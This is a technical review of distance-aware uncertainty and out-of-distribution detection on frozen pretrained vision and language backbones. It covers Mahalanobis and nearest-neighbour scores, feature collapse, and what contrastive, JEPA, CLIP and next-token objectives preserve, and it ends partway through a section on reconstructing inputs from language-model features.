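# Distance-aware uncertainty on large pretrained models

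## Distance-based uncertainty and the problem of feature collapse

Distance-based uncertainty methods estimate how much to trust a neural network's prediction. The network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called features. These methods then measure how far those features are from the features of the training data, and a large distance marks the input as unfamiliar. This takes one pass through one network. The main alternative, the deep ensemble, averages the predictions of several separately trained networks and estimates uncertainty from their disagreement, so each added network requires more computation.

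The methods aim to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and would shrink with more relevant data. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, contrast it with aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data and remains however much data one collects. For a model that has only seen digits, a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7 creates aleatoric uncertainty, while a photograph of a cat creates epistemic uncertainty. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) explains that distance can stand in for epistemic uncertainty because it also shrinks with more relevant data: an input far from the training features is no longer far once someone adds it to the training set. This argument assumes that the features keep unfamiliar inputs apart from familiar ones, which they can fail to do.

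Most current systems have a backbone, the pretrained network that turns an input into features, and a head, the small part on top that turns those features into a prediction or an uncertainty score. When the backbone's weights stay unchanged after pretraining, its outputs are called frozen features. Freezing lets one backbone serve many tasks, but no head can recover information that the backbone has discarded.

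### Why a softmax classifier can be confident far from its data

A standard classifier ends in a linear head. For each class k the head computes a score f_k, the logit, from the inner product of the features with a weight vector. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r)

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The confidence, which is the largest probability, therefore depends on how far the features are from the boundaries between classes, not on how close they are to any training example. As the features move away from the boundary into the region labelled "cat", confidence rises, and it keeps rising even when they are farther from the boundary than any cat in the training set.

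In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that scaling up an input drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 1 in almost every direction. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, so a network built from them divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. As an input x is scaled up to αx, it eventually enters one last region and stays there. Each logit then changes linearly with α at its own rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others widens without limit and the confidence tends to 1. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all logits by a constant, only delays this.

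Hein and colleagues proved the opposite for radial basis function (RBF) networks, whose outputs are sums of bumps centred on training points. Far from every centre, the bumps vanish and the probabilities approach 1/K for K classes. High confidence in regions without data is therefore a property of the architecture, not of classification itself. They also note that the ReLU theorem is limited for real images, because pixel values are bounded and images cannot lie arbitrarily far from the training data. The theorem also does not cover transformers, the architecture of nearly all large pretrained models, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. For transformers, it gives a reason to be wary of linear heads but does not predict the confidence on any particular input.

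### What distance awareness asks for

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, made the alternative precise. A model is distance aware if some uncertainty measure u(x), computed from its predictive distribution, satisfies

u(x) = v(d(x, training data))

where v is a monotonic function and d is a distance that means something for the kind of data at hand. For sentences, d should reflect similarity of meaning and not the number of differing letters. In plain terms, uncertainty grows as an input moves away from the training data. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts by weighting training examples according to their similarity to the new input, has this property under a suitable similarity function.

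They justify the definition with a worst-case argument. If an adversary can choose any true labels outside the training domain, the best prediction is a mixture of the model's own answer, weighted by the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, and a uniform guess over the classes, weighted by the probability that it does not. Computing those weights requires some notion of distance from the training data. But the adversary is a strong assumption. In the later journal version, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) point out that a classifier that has learned "truck" has no reason to guess uniformly when shown a pickup truck. The argument is most persuasive for inputs that are clearly unlike the training data.

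The definition takes d to be the average distance to all training examples. When the data form several clusters, this average can be lower in the empty space between the clusters than in the clusters themselves. For three tight, equally large clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 1, the average distance is about 0.67 at a corner and 0.58 at the centre, where there are no data. Scores used in practice therefore tend to measure distance to the nearest class or the nearest examples.

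### Near and far, and how researchers score a detector

Researchers usually test these methods on detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are inputs that do not come from the distribution of a stated reference dataset. Inputs that do are called in-distribution (ID). Near-OOD inputs resemble the reference data and typically belong to new classes in the same domain, while far-OOD inputs come from a plainly different domain. The usual small example takes as its reference CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as "ship" and "frog". CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes of the same sort of photograph, is then near-OOD, and SVHN, a set of house numbers cropped from street photographs, is far-OOD. The line between near and far is a convention, and a pair of datasets that is far for one backbone may be near for another.

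AUROC and FPR@95 measure how well a detector separates OOD inputs from ID inputs. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs; lower is better. Setting that threshold requires only ID data, which matters in deployment because nobody has a sample of the OOD inputs the detector will encounter.

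AUROC can look respectable even when FPR@95 is high. On *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark of hard OOD images found in the ImageNet validation set, the best AUROC with the largest backbone tested was 0.81. The lowest FPR@95 with that backbone was 64.4%, meaning that nearly two thirds of the OOD images were still classified as in-distribution.

Softmax confidence is a usable OOD score, and it can be a good one when the features are strong. In *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026), an ordinary linear head on frozen features from DINOv3-Huge, an image backbone from Meta, accepted only 3.2% of SVHN images with CIFAR-10 as the reference. This result is consistent with the theorem about ReLU networks, because detection requires OOD inputs to score lower than ID inputs, and a confidence of 0.95 is low if almost every ID input gets 0.999.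 The result sets a baseline that any distance-based score has to beat.

### Three density scores

The features of input x are z = φ(x). The scores below measure how sparse the training features are near z.

The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. It requires labelled training data. From N examples, N_c of them in class c, compute the mean of each class and one covariance matrix that all classes share:

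μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i in c} z_i

Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (z_i − μ_c)(z_i − μ_c)ᵀ

S_class(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by the spread of the data along it, and taking the minimum selects the closest class. Strictly, this is a squared distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking of inputs. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the OOD set, the score had an FPR@95 of 45.5%, compared with 67.5% for softmax confidence. Adding a small perturbation to each input and combining several layers reduced it to 3.6%.

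Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, dropped the labels. Their version fits a single mean μ and a single covariance Σ₀ to all training features together:

S_global(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (z − μ)

On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it matched the class-conditional score, with an AUROC of 0.939 for both. Label-free scoring especially suits language models, since their inputs seldom come with class labels. However, an input at the overall mean scores zero, the most familiar value possible, even if no training example is nearby, as the triangle of clusters illustrates.

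The k-nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, first scale every feature vector to length 1 and then take the distance to the k-th closest training example:

S_kNN(z) = ‖z/‖z‖ − z_(k)‖

where z_(k) is that example's normalized feature vector; they used k = 50 for CIFAR-10. A statistical test on their features rejected the bell-shaped class distributions that the Mahalanobis scores presuppose. Averaged over five OOD sets, nearest neighbours gave an FPR@95 of 29.2% against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis distance on the same network. The average conceals a large reversal, though. On SVHN the Mahalanobis distance was much better (9.2% against 28.0%), and on Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, much worse (83.5% against 47.8%). With identical features underneath,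 differences of that size can only come from how each score reads them.

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, rewrite the Mahalanobis score in a way that shows where its sensitivity lies. Let u_i be the principal directions of the covariance matrix and λ_i the variance along each. For a class mean μ_c the score becomes

Σ_i (u_iᵀ(z − μ_c))² / λ_i

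Mahalanobis distance gives a deviation of a given size more weight in directions where the training data vary little. A point's Mahalanobis distance from the mean equals its Euclidean distance from the mean after whitening, a linear transformation that makes the features uncorrelated, with zero mean and unit variance.

### Feature collapse and the two-sided condition

All of these scores depend only on z, so if the backbone maps an unfamiliar input to the same point as a familiar one, both get the same score. In this failure, called feature collapse, different inputs have the same or nearly the same features, so no head can tell them apart. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes it from neural collapse, the tendency of training examples of one class to cluster around their class mean. Tight clusters are harmless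 as long as inputs from outside those classes are not mapped onto them.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, showed how training can produce collapse. They studied networks trained jointly with a Gaussian process head. The training objective contains a complexity penalty that falls when the features of different inputs line up, so the optimizer gains by squeezing them together. In a two-dimensional demonstration with two classes, the unconstrained network pressed the whole plane onto a single line, and a point from empty space ended up on top of one of the classes. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, one such model without constraints reached 93.6% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.498, which is chance. A version with constraints reached 0.959. The two versions used different architectures, so the constraints may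 not deserve credit for the entire gap. Still, the unconstrained model shows that high accuracy is no protection against collapse.

The standard remedy is to demand that the feature map h respect distances in both directions:

L₁ · d(x, x′) ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ · d(x, x′), with 0 < L₁ < L₂

Such a map is bi-Lipschitz. The lower bound prevents feature collapse by ensuring that different inputs have different features. The upper bound ensures that a small change to an input cannot cause a large change in its features.

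Networks with residual connections compute x + g(x) in each block, and spectral normalization rescales the weight matrices inside g to limit how much g can stretch distances. If g scales distances by at most a factor α < 1, the block scales every distance by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, and these bounds multiply across blocks.

That guarantee does not hold for the networks people use. Smith, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?*, proved that no map from a space of n dimensions into one of fewer dimensions can be bi-Lipschitz. The intuition is that at any input, a small step in some directions leaves the features unchanged to a first approximation, because the output has fewer dimensions than the input. Many such steps in a row can move the input a long way while barely changing its features. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels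 has 150,528 numbers, and a typical backbone outputs about a thousand, so every practical image backbone maps some distant inputs to nearly the same features.

A backbone loses little by ignoring most directions in pixel space, because they lead to images that no camera would produce. Liu and colleagues therefore define the distance d between inputs that actually occur, and want it to reflect differences in meaning. But spectral normalization controls distances in the raw input, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) objects that a suitable distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. A network could preserve pixel distances and still miss the one small detail that distinguishes an input from the training data.

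### A toy map: masked differences and true collapse

Low detection scores do not always mean collapse. Consider a backbone with two inputs and two features:

f(x1, x2) = (x1, e·x2)

where e is a constant. In the training data x1 and x2 are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

With e = 0.01, the input (0, 10), which lies ten standard deviations out along x2, has features (0, 0.1). Its raw feature distance from the mean is only 0.1, while a typical training example lies at a distance of about 1, so by raw distance this extreme input looks more ordinary than most of the training set. Whitening rescales the second feature by its training standard deviation of 0.01, so a value of 0.1 is again ten standard deviations from the mean. The constant e cancels, so any nonzero value of e would give the same whitened distance.

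If e = 0, the inputs (0, 10) and (0, 0) both have features (0, 0). Whitening has no difference to rescale, and no other function of the features can separate the two inputs.

The case e = 0.01 is a masked difference, in which the features retain the difference between inputs but the chosen distance gives it too little weight to reveal it. A better head fixes this. The case e = 0 is feature collapse, which only a change to the backbone can fix. The two-sided condition also separates the cases, since the map with e = 0.01 satisfies it with L₁ = 0.01 and the map with e = 0 satisfies it for no positive L₁. Meeting the condition is therefore not enough to make raw distances informative. Twelve residual blocks with α = 0.5 guarantee an L₁ of only about 0.0002.

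In practice the distinction is less clear. Features are noisy, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the second coordinate would shrink the whitened distance from 10 to about 1. The difference would then be lost for most purposes, even though e is not zero. The head can also hide the difference again. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) adds a small constant to every variance before inverting the covariance matrix, a routine step that keeps the inversion stable. In the toy example, a constant of 0.01 is a hundred times the variance of the second feature and has the same effect as the noise. Sample size matters too. With k = 50 and unnormalized features, the nearest-neighbour score flags the input (0, 10) when there are 10,000 training examples but misses it when there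 are 1,000.

Kamoi and Kobayashi found something close to the toy map in a real network. They took a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and sorted its 512 feature directions by variance. A classifier using only the nine highest-variance directions reached 94.1% accuracy, as good as one using all 512, while a classifier using the other 503 reached only 20.5%. Yet the 503 directions that contributed little to classification were better for detecting unfamiliar images from SVHN. The class-conditional Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.941 on those directions and 0.881 on the top nine. Plain Euclidean distance, which the high-variance directions dominate, reached 0.893.

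In experiments on pretrained models, a head's success is therefore more conclusive than its failure. If any head separates two sets of inputs, the features must differ between them, which rules out collapse for those sets. If one head fails, the features may have collapsed or the head may be masking the difference. Only testing other heads, or training a classifier directly to tell the two sets apart, can narrow down the cause.

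### The pretrained models and the claims to test

Several model families recur in this literature. The supervised vision transformer (ViT) learns to assign labels to images. OpenAI's CLIP learns to match images with their captions. Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, without labels or captions. Among language models, Google's BERT and RoBERTa, Meta's retrained version of it, learn to fill in missing words, while Meta's LLaMA and Alibaba's Qwen learn to predict the next piece of text. Their developers generally did not impose a two-sided distance condition on these models. If their features still support good distance-based uncertainty, the reason must be the data, the objective or the scale.

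Barkley and colleagues conclude from experiments with frozen vision and language backbones that strong modern features already hold enough structure for label-free detection, and that the choice of detector matters less as backbones grow. Janiak and colleagues are more cautious because they found that the same Mahalanobis score can work on one pretrained model and fail on another.

The case for relying on pretraining comes down to three claims:

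- Pretrained features keep the information that separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.
- A simple head, such as a Mahalanobis score or a Gaussian process, can read that information.
- Training methods that preserve distances are therefore unnecessary.

Feature collapse would refute the claim about information, while masked differences would be consistent with that claim but would be evidence against simple heads. The conclusion about training doesn't follow from the other two claims alone. Even if a backbone's features already work tolerably well, distance-aware training might improve them, and only a direct comparison can show whether it does.

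## What pretraining objectives keep and discard

Whether a backbone keeps a difference between two inputs depends first on its training loss, which can reward keeping the difference, reward removing it, or do neither. A supervised classifier's loss, for instance, rewards keeping differences between classes but not within a class, as the section on fine-tuning discusses. Most backbones in this literature were trained without class labels, and their losses reward keeping other differences.

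### Contrastive learning and invariance to augmentations

Contrastive learning makes random alterations, called augmentations, to each training image. The standard recipe crops the image, jitters its colours and blurs it. The network learns to give altered copies of one image similar features and different images dissimilar features. Write φ(x) for the features of image x, T for a random augmentation and x′ for the other images. The usual loss, InfoNCE, is the average of

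−log [ a / (a + Σ_{x′} exp(−t‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²)) ], where a = exp(−t‖φ(Tx) − φ(x)‖²)

The constant t is the inverse temperature, and a larger t makes the closest competing images count for more.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Gaussianization*, split the amount by which this loss exceeds its minimum into two terms. For features of length 1 and an unlimited supply of other images,

excess = 2βΔ + U

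where β is again an inverse temperature, Δ is a quarter of the mean squared distance between the features of two copies of the same image, and U measures how far the features are from an even spread over the unit sphere. Neither term can be negative, so the loss reaches its minimum only when both are zero. Δ = 0 means that two altered copies of an image have the same features with probability 1.

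The loss therefore makes features invariant to augmentation. Suppose that colour jitter can turn a red car and an otherwise identical blue car into the same purple car. When the loss is at its minimum, every copy of either car has the same features as the purple one, so the red and blue cars have the same features too. This is called feature collapse, and it lowers the loss. A shift that resembles an augmentation, such as a colour cast, a tighter crop or a loss of focus, can thus vanish from the features before they reach any head. That is harmless if the shift doesn't affect the task, but it means that a new bird species that differs from a known one only in hue can go undetected.

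Real networks do not reach the minimum of the loss, and augmentations have limited strength. A colour change far outside the jitter range never occurred in training, so the loss does not constrain how the network represents it.

The U term rewards spreading different images apart, regardless of which differences are used to separate them. Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, worked out an optimum for simplified augmentations: crops that wrap around the image's edges, changes of brightness and contrast, and a blur that deletes all detail finer than some cut-off. One optimal representation measures the image's energy at a set of spatial frequencies below the cut-off and divides each measurement by its average over the dataset. It ignores phase, which determines where the light and dark bands of each frequency fall, so scrambling the phases turns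 a photograph into a formless texture without changing these features. Other optimal representations might separate the photograph from the texture, but the loss does not favor them. The result assumes image statistics that are the same at every position, and Torralba and Weiss note that harder augmentations are needed before the features become useful for recognition.

### Dimensional collapse

Contrastive training can also cause dimensional collapse, in which features fill only a low-dimensional subspace of the feature space. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) identifies two mechanisms that cause it.

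One is strong augmentation. For a network with a single linear layer, z = Wx, they showed that gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rate

dW/dt = W(Σ₀ − Σ₁)

where Σ₀ is a weighted covariance of the differences between images and Σ₁ is the same for the differences between an image and its augmented copy. (Here t is training time.) If the two matrices stay fixed, weights grow in directions where the data vary more than the augmentations do, and shrink towards zero where the augmentations vary more.

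Take three directions, say shape, texture and colour, with these matrices:

Σ₀ = diag(1, 1, 1), Σ₁ = diag(0.1, 0.5, 1.8)

The growth rates are 0.9, 0.5 and −0.8. If all weights start at 1 and each input direction has variance 1, after three units of time the features have covariance diag(221, 20, 0.008), with almost no variance left in colour.

Effective rank puts a number on this. Divide each eigenvalue λ_i of the feature covariance by their sum to get shares p_i, and compute

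effective rank = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

It equals the number of dimensions when all directions have equal variance, and 1 when one direction has all the variance. In the example, it falls from 3 to 1.33.

A low effective rank does not by itself mean feature collapse. The colour direction still has a variance of 0.008, so whitening could restore it if noise in the features is small enough. Whether the loss removes a direction completely depends on the temperature as well as the augmentations. Torralba and Weiss derived the best final linear layer for an approximation to InfoNCE that is exact when features are Gaussian. In effect, their solution divides a fixed budget of variance among the directions, starting with those that augmentations disturb least. With the same three ratios of augmentation to data variance, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.8, and a total budget of 1, their formula gives the following variances:

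| Inverse temperature t | Shape | Texture | Colour | Status of colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | feature collapse |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.005 | masked difference |

The other mechanism needs no strong augmentation. Jing and colleagues proved that in a network with two linear layers, the layers' directions line up during training. Each direction then grows in each layer at a rate proportional to its strength there times the square of its strength in the other layer, so strong directions grow faster than weak ones. Suppose one direction starts at strength 1 in both layers and another at 0.1, and the training objective favors both equally. The stronger grows sevenfold in the time the weaker takes to grow by half a percent. Because the directions differ only in how fast they grow, the weak ones stay very weak but do not disappear.

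Jing and colleagues also found the effect in a network trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs with SimCLR, a standard contrastive method. They computed the covariance of its 128-dimensional embeddings on the validation images, and a number of the singular values had dropped to zero. These embeddings come from the projector, a small network that sits on top of the backbone during training. When they trained without a projector, the collapse appeared in the backbone's own features, so the projector seems to protect the backbone from much of it. *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) proposes that if the backbone confines the effects of augmentation to a few directions, the projector can discard those directions and keep the rest. Users normally discard the projector and take features from the backbone, which is also the better choice for distance-based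 uncertainty.

### Variance and decorrelation terms

Some methods counter collapse with explicit penalties. VICReg, for example, adds two terms to the reward for matching copies. A variance term penalizes any feature coordinate whose standard deviation falls below 1, and a decorrelation term penalizes the squares of the off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix. Two small matrices show why both are necessary:

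C₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 0]], C₂ = [[1, 1], [1, 1]]

In C₁ the second coordinate is constant, which the variance term penalizes. In C₂ both coordinates have variance 1, so the variance term does not penalize them, but they are copies of each other and the effective rank is 1. Only the decorrelation term penalizes this duplication. The effective rank is at its maximum when the coordinates are uncorrelated and every variance is 1.

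Features can have full rank and still collapse. Zhao and colleagues show that VICReg's loss is also at its minimum when the network maps every image to one of 2d points, two on each of the d coordinate axes. In two dimensions these points are (±√2, 0) and (0, ±√2). If the network uses them equally often, the features have mean zero, variance 1 in each coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. Their effective rank is then 2, the maximum, even though there are only four distinct feature vectors. Effective rank also describes only the data used to compute it, so a backbone with a high effective rank on ImageNet can still fail to separate two kinds of tumour.

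These penalties also depend on the batch, the set of examples the network processes in one training step. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) explains that contrastive methods need enough other images in the batch to push each image's representation away from, while VICReg needs enough images to estimate variances. Both protections weaken in small batches, which are common in 3D medical imaging because a single scan can fill a processor's memory.

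### Self-distillation and Gaussian features

DINO and its successors use self-distillation. A student network sees one altered copy of an image and learns to match the output of a teacher network, a slowly updated average of the student, on another copy. As in contrastive learning, this rewards ignoring augmentations, but nothing explicitly pushes different images apart. DINO prevents collapse partly by subtracting a running average from the teacher's outputs. This makes it hard to derive from the loss which differences between images the features preserve.

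*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces such devices with an explicit target. It is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the features of one view of an input from those of another. It trains the features to follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. The regularizer projects the features onto random lines and compares the distribution along each line with a bell curve. It compares whole distributions because, as Balestriero and LeCun prove, matching any finite number of moments (mean, variance, skewness and so on) does not rule out other distributions. VICReg's 2d points are an example.

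Balestriero and LeCun also prove that the isotropic Gaussian minimizes a measure of prediction error for simple heads when the downstream task is unknown. They compare distributions with a fixed total variance and assume some smoothness. This error is in predicting labels, not in detecting unfamiliar inputs. *SPHERE-JEPA* (2026) disputes the choice of a Gaussian target, arguing that its uneven density biases nearest-neighbour estimates and that a uniform distribution on a sphere avoids this.

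#### Where the data density goes

Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Embeddings*, connect such targets to the density of the data. To give data of uneven density an even spread, a network has to stretch the regions where inputs are common and compress those where they are rare. It therefore has to learn where the data are dense. The amount of stretching at an input x depends on the singular values σ_k of the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how the features respond to small changes in x. Their density estimate, JEPA-SCORE, adds up the logarithms:

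JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ_k log σ_k(x)

A one-dimensional example shows how this affects distances. Suppose 90% of the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% lie evenly between 1 and 2. The increasing map that spreads the data evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 has slope 0.9 in the common region and 0.1 in the rare one. Two common inputs half a unit apart have features 0.45 apart, while two rare inputs the same distance apart have features 0.05 apart. The training features are equally dense everywhere, so a nearest-neighbour score rates rare and common inputs as equally familiar. The slope of the map still contains the information about density, but the positions of the features do not.

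If features were spread perfectly evenly, the density scores of the previous section would thus fail to detect inputs that are rare in the pretraining data. The problem is smaller when the reference dataset covers only a narrow part of the pretraining data. For example, the features of CIFAR-10 images would occupy only part of the space, so distance from that part can still be informative.

The theorem assumes that training has reached its minimum and that the features have many dimensions. It also recovers the density only up to a rescaling within each set of inputs that share the same features, so it cannot undo collapse. On artificial data with a known density, the correlation between JEPA-SCORE and the true log density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94. On DINOv2, I-JEPA (another model of this family) and MetaCLIP (a version of CLIP), images of galaxies and handwritten digits tended to score lower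 than ImageNet photographs. This suggests that the Jacobian of a pretrained model contains usable information about familiarity. But Balestriero and colleagues report only histograms for these models, not detection rates, and both comparisons are far-OOD. The score also takes a lot of compute. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) notes that the Jacobian is often too large for exact computation to be practical.

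#### When features preserve distances between causes

The most favourable theorem for distance awareness comes from Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*. They suppose that a few hidden variables z, such as an object's position and the lighting, generate each image through an unknown process. If the variables are independent and Gaussian, and the two views of an image have hidden variables related by

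z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · noise, with 0 < ρ < 1

then the features that minimize the LeJEPA loss are a rotation or reflection of z. Rotations and reflections preserve distances, so the features satisfy the two-sided condition exactly, with L₁ = L₂ = 1, for distances between hidden variables. Unlike distances between pixels, these are distances with a meaning.

The proof uses the correlation of a feature between the two views. A linear function of a hidden variable has correlation ρ, a purely quadratic one has ρ², and a cubic one has ρ³. Since ρ is below 1, any nonlinearity in the features lowers the agreement that the loss rewards.

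The theorem assumes that every hidden variable has the same ρ, but real augmentations change colour a great deal and object identity hardly at all. Suppose object shape has ρ = 0.9 and colour has ρ = 0.5, and the loss requires only that two features have unit variance and no correlation with each other. A quadratic function of shape has correlation 0.9² = 0.81, above colour's 0.5, so the best pair of features is shape and that quadratic function, which leaves out colour. The theorem also needs as many features as hidden variables. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) shows that the Gaussian loses its special status when the hidden variables are angles or directions, such as the joints of a robot arm.

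Klindt and colleagues also prove a version for imperfect training, in which the features stay close to a rotation of z. This version bounds only the average squared error over the training distribution. Rare inputs contribute almost nothing to that average, so the features can be badly distorted on those inputs, where an uncertainty estimate matters most.

Whether LeJEPA keeps or discards what augmentations change also depends on the balance between its two loss terms. In experiments on artificial data, Zhao and colleagues found that encoders kept the style of the individual view when the weight on matching views was below a threshold, and lost it above that threshold. With the Gaussian regularizer, the threshold falls as the batch size grows. Two LeJEPA models trained on the same images could therefore differ in whether a colour shift shows up in their features.

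### Image-text matching and CLIP-blind pairs

CLIP applies a contrastive loss to images and captions. Each image should be more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, and the reverse. For very large batches the ideal similarity between image x and caption c is

s(x, c) = log [ p(c | x) / p(c) ] + constant

where p(c | x) is the probability that someone would write caption c for image x. The loss therefore rewards keeping a difference between two images to the extent that it changes their likely captions. If two images have the same caption probabilities, their ideal similarities to all captions are equal too. As long as the caption embeddings vary in every direction of the space, the two images then need identical embeddings. So the loss rewards removing whatever captions leave out, such as which way a dog is facing or whether a door is slightly open. As with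 the projector in contrastive learning, this applies to the final embedding, and earlier layers of the image backbone may retain more.

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) looked for such losses directly by searching for pairs of images with similar CLIP embeddings but different DINOv2 embeddings, which it called CLIP-blind pairs. People inspected the pairs and wrote simple questions about the visible differences. The questions were used to test multimodal language models, most of which at the time encoded images with CLIP's backbone. A model received a point only if it answered correctly for both images in a pair. All the models tested did poorly, including OpenAI's GPT-4V.

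The similar embeddings alone establish only a masked difference, because they are not identical and another distance might separate the images. The wrong answers strengthen the case for collapse somewhat, since a trained language model can use image features much more flexibly than cosine similarity can. But these models learned to answer general questions, not to find these particular details, so a classifier trained on the pairs' features might still tell the images apart. The section on model size and pretraining data covers tests of that kind.

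The search selected pairs that DINOv2 separates, so the pairs do not show that DINOv2 keeps more information than CLIP overall. The opposite search could find pairs that only CLIP separates. The pairs also come from early 2024 and the CLIP models of that time, so they demonstrate a weakness of caption matching but do not measure the error rate of newer encoders.

### Next-token prediction and injectivity

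To predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), the last layer of a model such as LLaMA or Qwen turns the features at the final position, called the last-token state, into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The loss rewards keeping any difference between prompts that changes what comes next and, at least in the last layer, removing other differences. For example, "Two plus two equals" and "One plus three equals" should both produce "four", and the surest way to give them identical predictions is to give them identical last-token states. The loss puts less pressure on earlier layers to remove such differences, because later positions in the text also use those layers' features.

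Even so, exact collapse essentially never happens in these models. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder-only transformers, the type of network in nearly all current language models, are almost surely injective: different prompts have different last-token states. The proof has three steps:

- For any two prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the distance is positive, which rules out zero everywhere.
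- Random initialization draws the weights from a continuous distribution, so the probability of landing in a set of volume zero is zero.
- A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region with positive volume into a set of volume zero. Training therefore does not create collisions.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, a finite prompt length, a finite number of training steps, smooth activation functions and exact arithmetic. Someone could still build a collision on purpose, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding. To check the theorem on real models, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. The smallest distance between two states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last.

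#### Why injectivity gives no useful lower bound

Injectivity guarantees nonzero distances between the representations of different inputs, but those distances may be too small to use. The toy map (x1, e·x2) from the previous section is injective when e = 10⁻¹², yet any noise or rounding destroys its second feature. The theorem also holds for an untrained transformer with random weights, so it cannot be used to distinguish good features from meaningless ones.

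For a finite set of prompts, injectivity does imply some positive lower bound, and von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, measured how large it is. He defined two quantities for a map F from prompts s to last-token states:

margin = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖

α = min ‖F(s) − F(s′)‖ / (number of positions at which s and s′ differ)

Both minima run over pairs of different prompts. Changes to the features smaller than half the margin keep all prompts distinct, while a larger change can merge two of them. The constant α corresponds to L₁ in the two-sided condition, with the number of differing tokens as the distance between inputs. Von Strauss estimated the margin and α from the worst 1% of cases instead of the strict minimum to limit the influence of single outliers.

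In a small GPT-2 model, α was about 0.002 relative to the average length of a feature vector, so in the worst 1% of pairs each differing token accounted for less than 0.2% of that length. In LLaMA-3 and Qwen models, α tended to fall as prompts grew longer, partly because α divides the distance between features by the number of differing tokens. Two unrelated prompts differ at nearly every position, so that number grows with prompt length even if the distance stays the same. The normalized margins were fairly stable.

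The missing bound matters when features are rounded. When von Strauss rounded the features of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 8 bits per coordinate, all his sampled prompts stayed distinct. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs that had been masked differences before rounding collided, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in 4-bit models, but they rounded the weights and left the features continuous.

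The number of differing tokens is a poor measure of difference in meaning, so even a large α would not amount to distance awareness. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can preserve it while replacing every word. A detector needs unfamiliar prompts as a group to lie apart from familiar ones, and neither the theorem nor these measurements cover groups of prompts.

### Reconstructing the input

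A stricter test of what features retain is to recover the input from them. Nikolaou and colleagues did this for text with an algorithm called SIPIT, which recovers tokens from left to right. At each step, it runs the model on the tokens recovered so far plus a candidate for the next one, and keeps the candidate whose features match the observed ones. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

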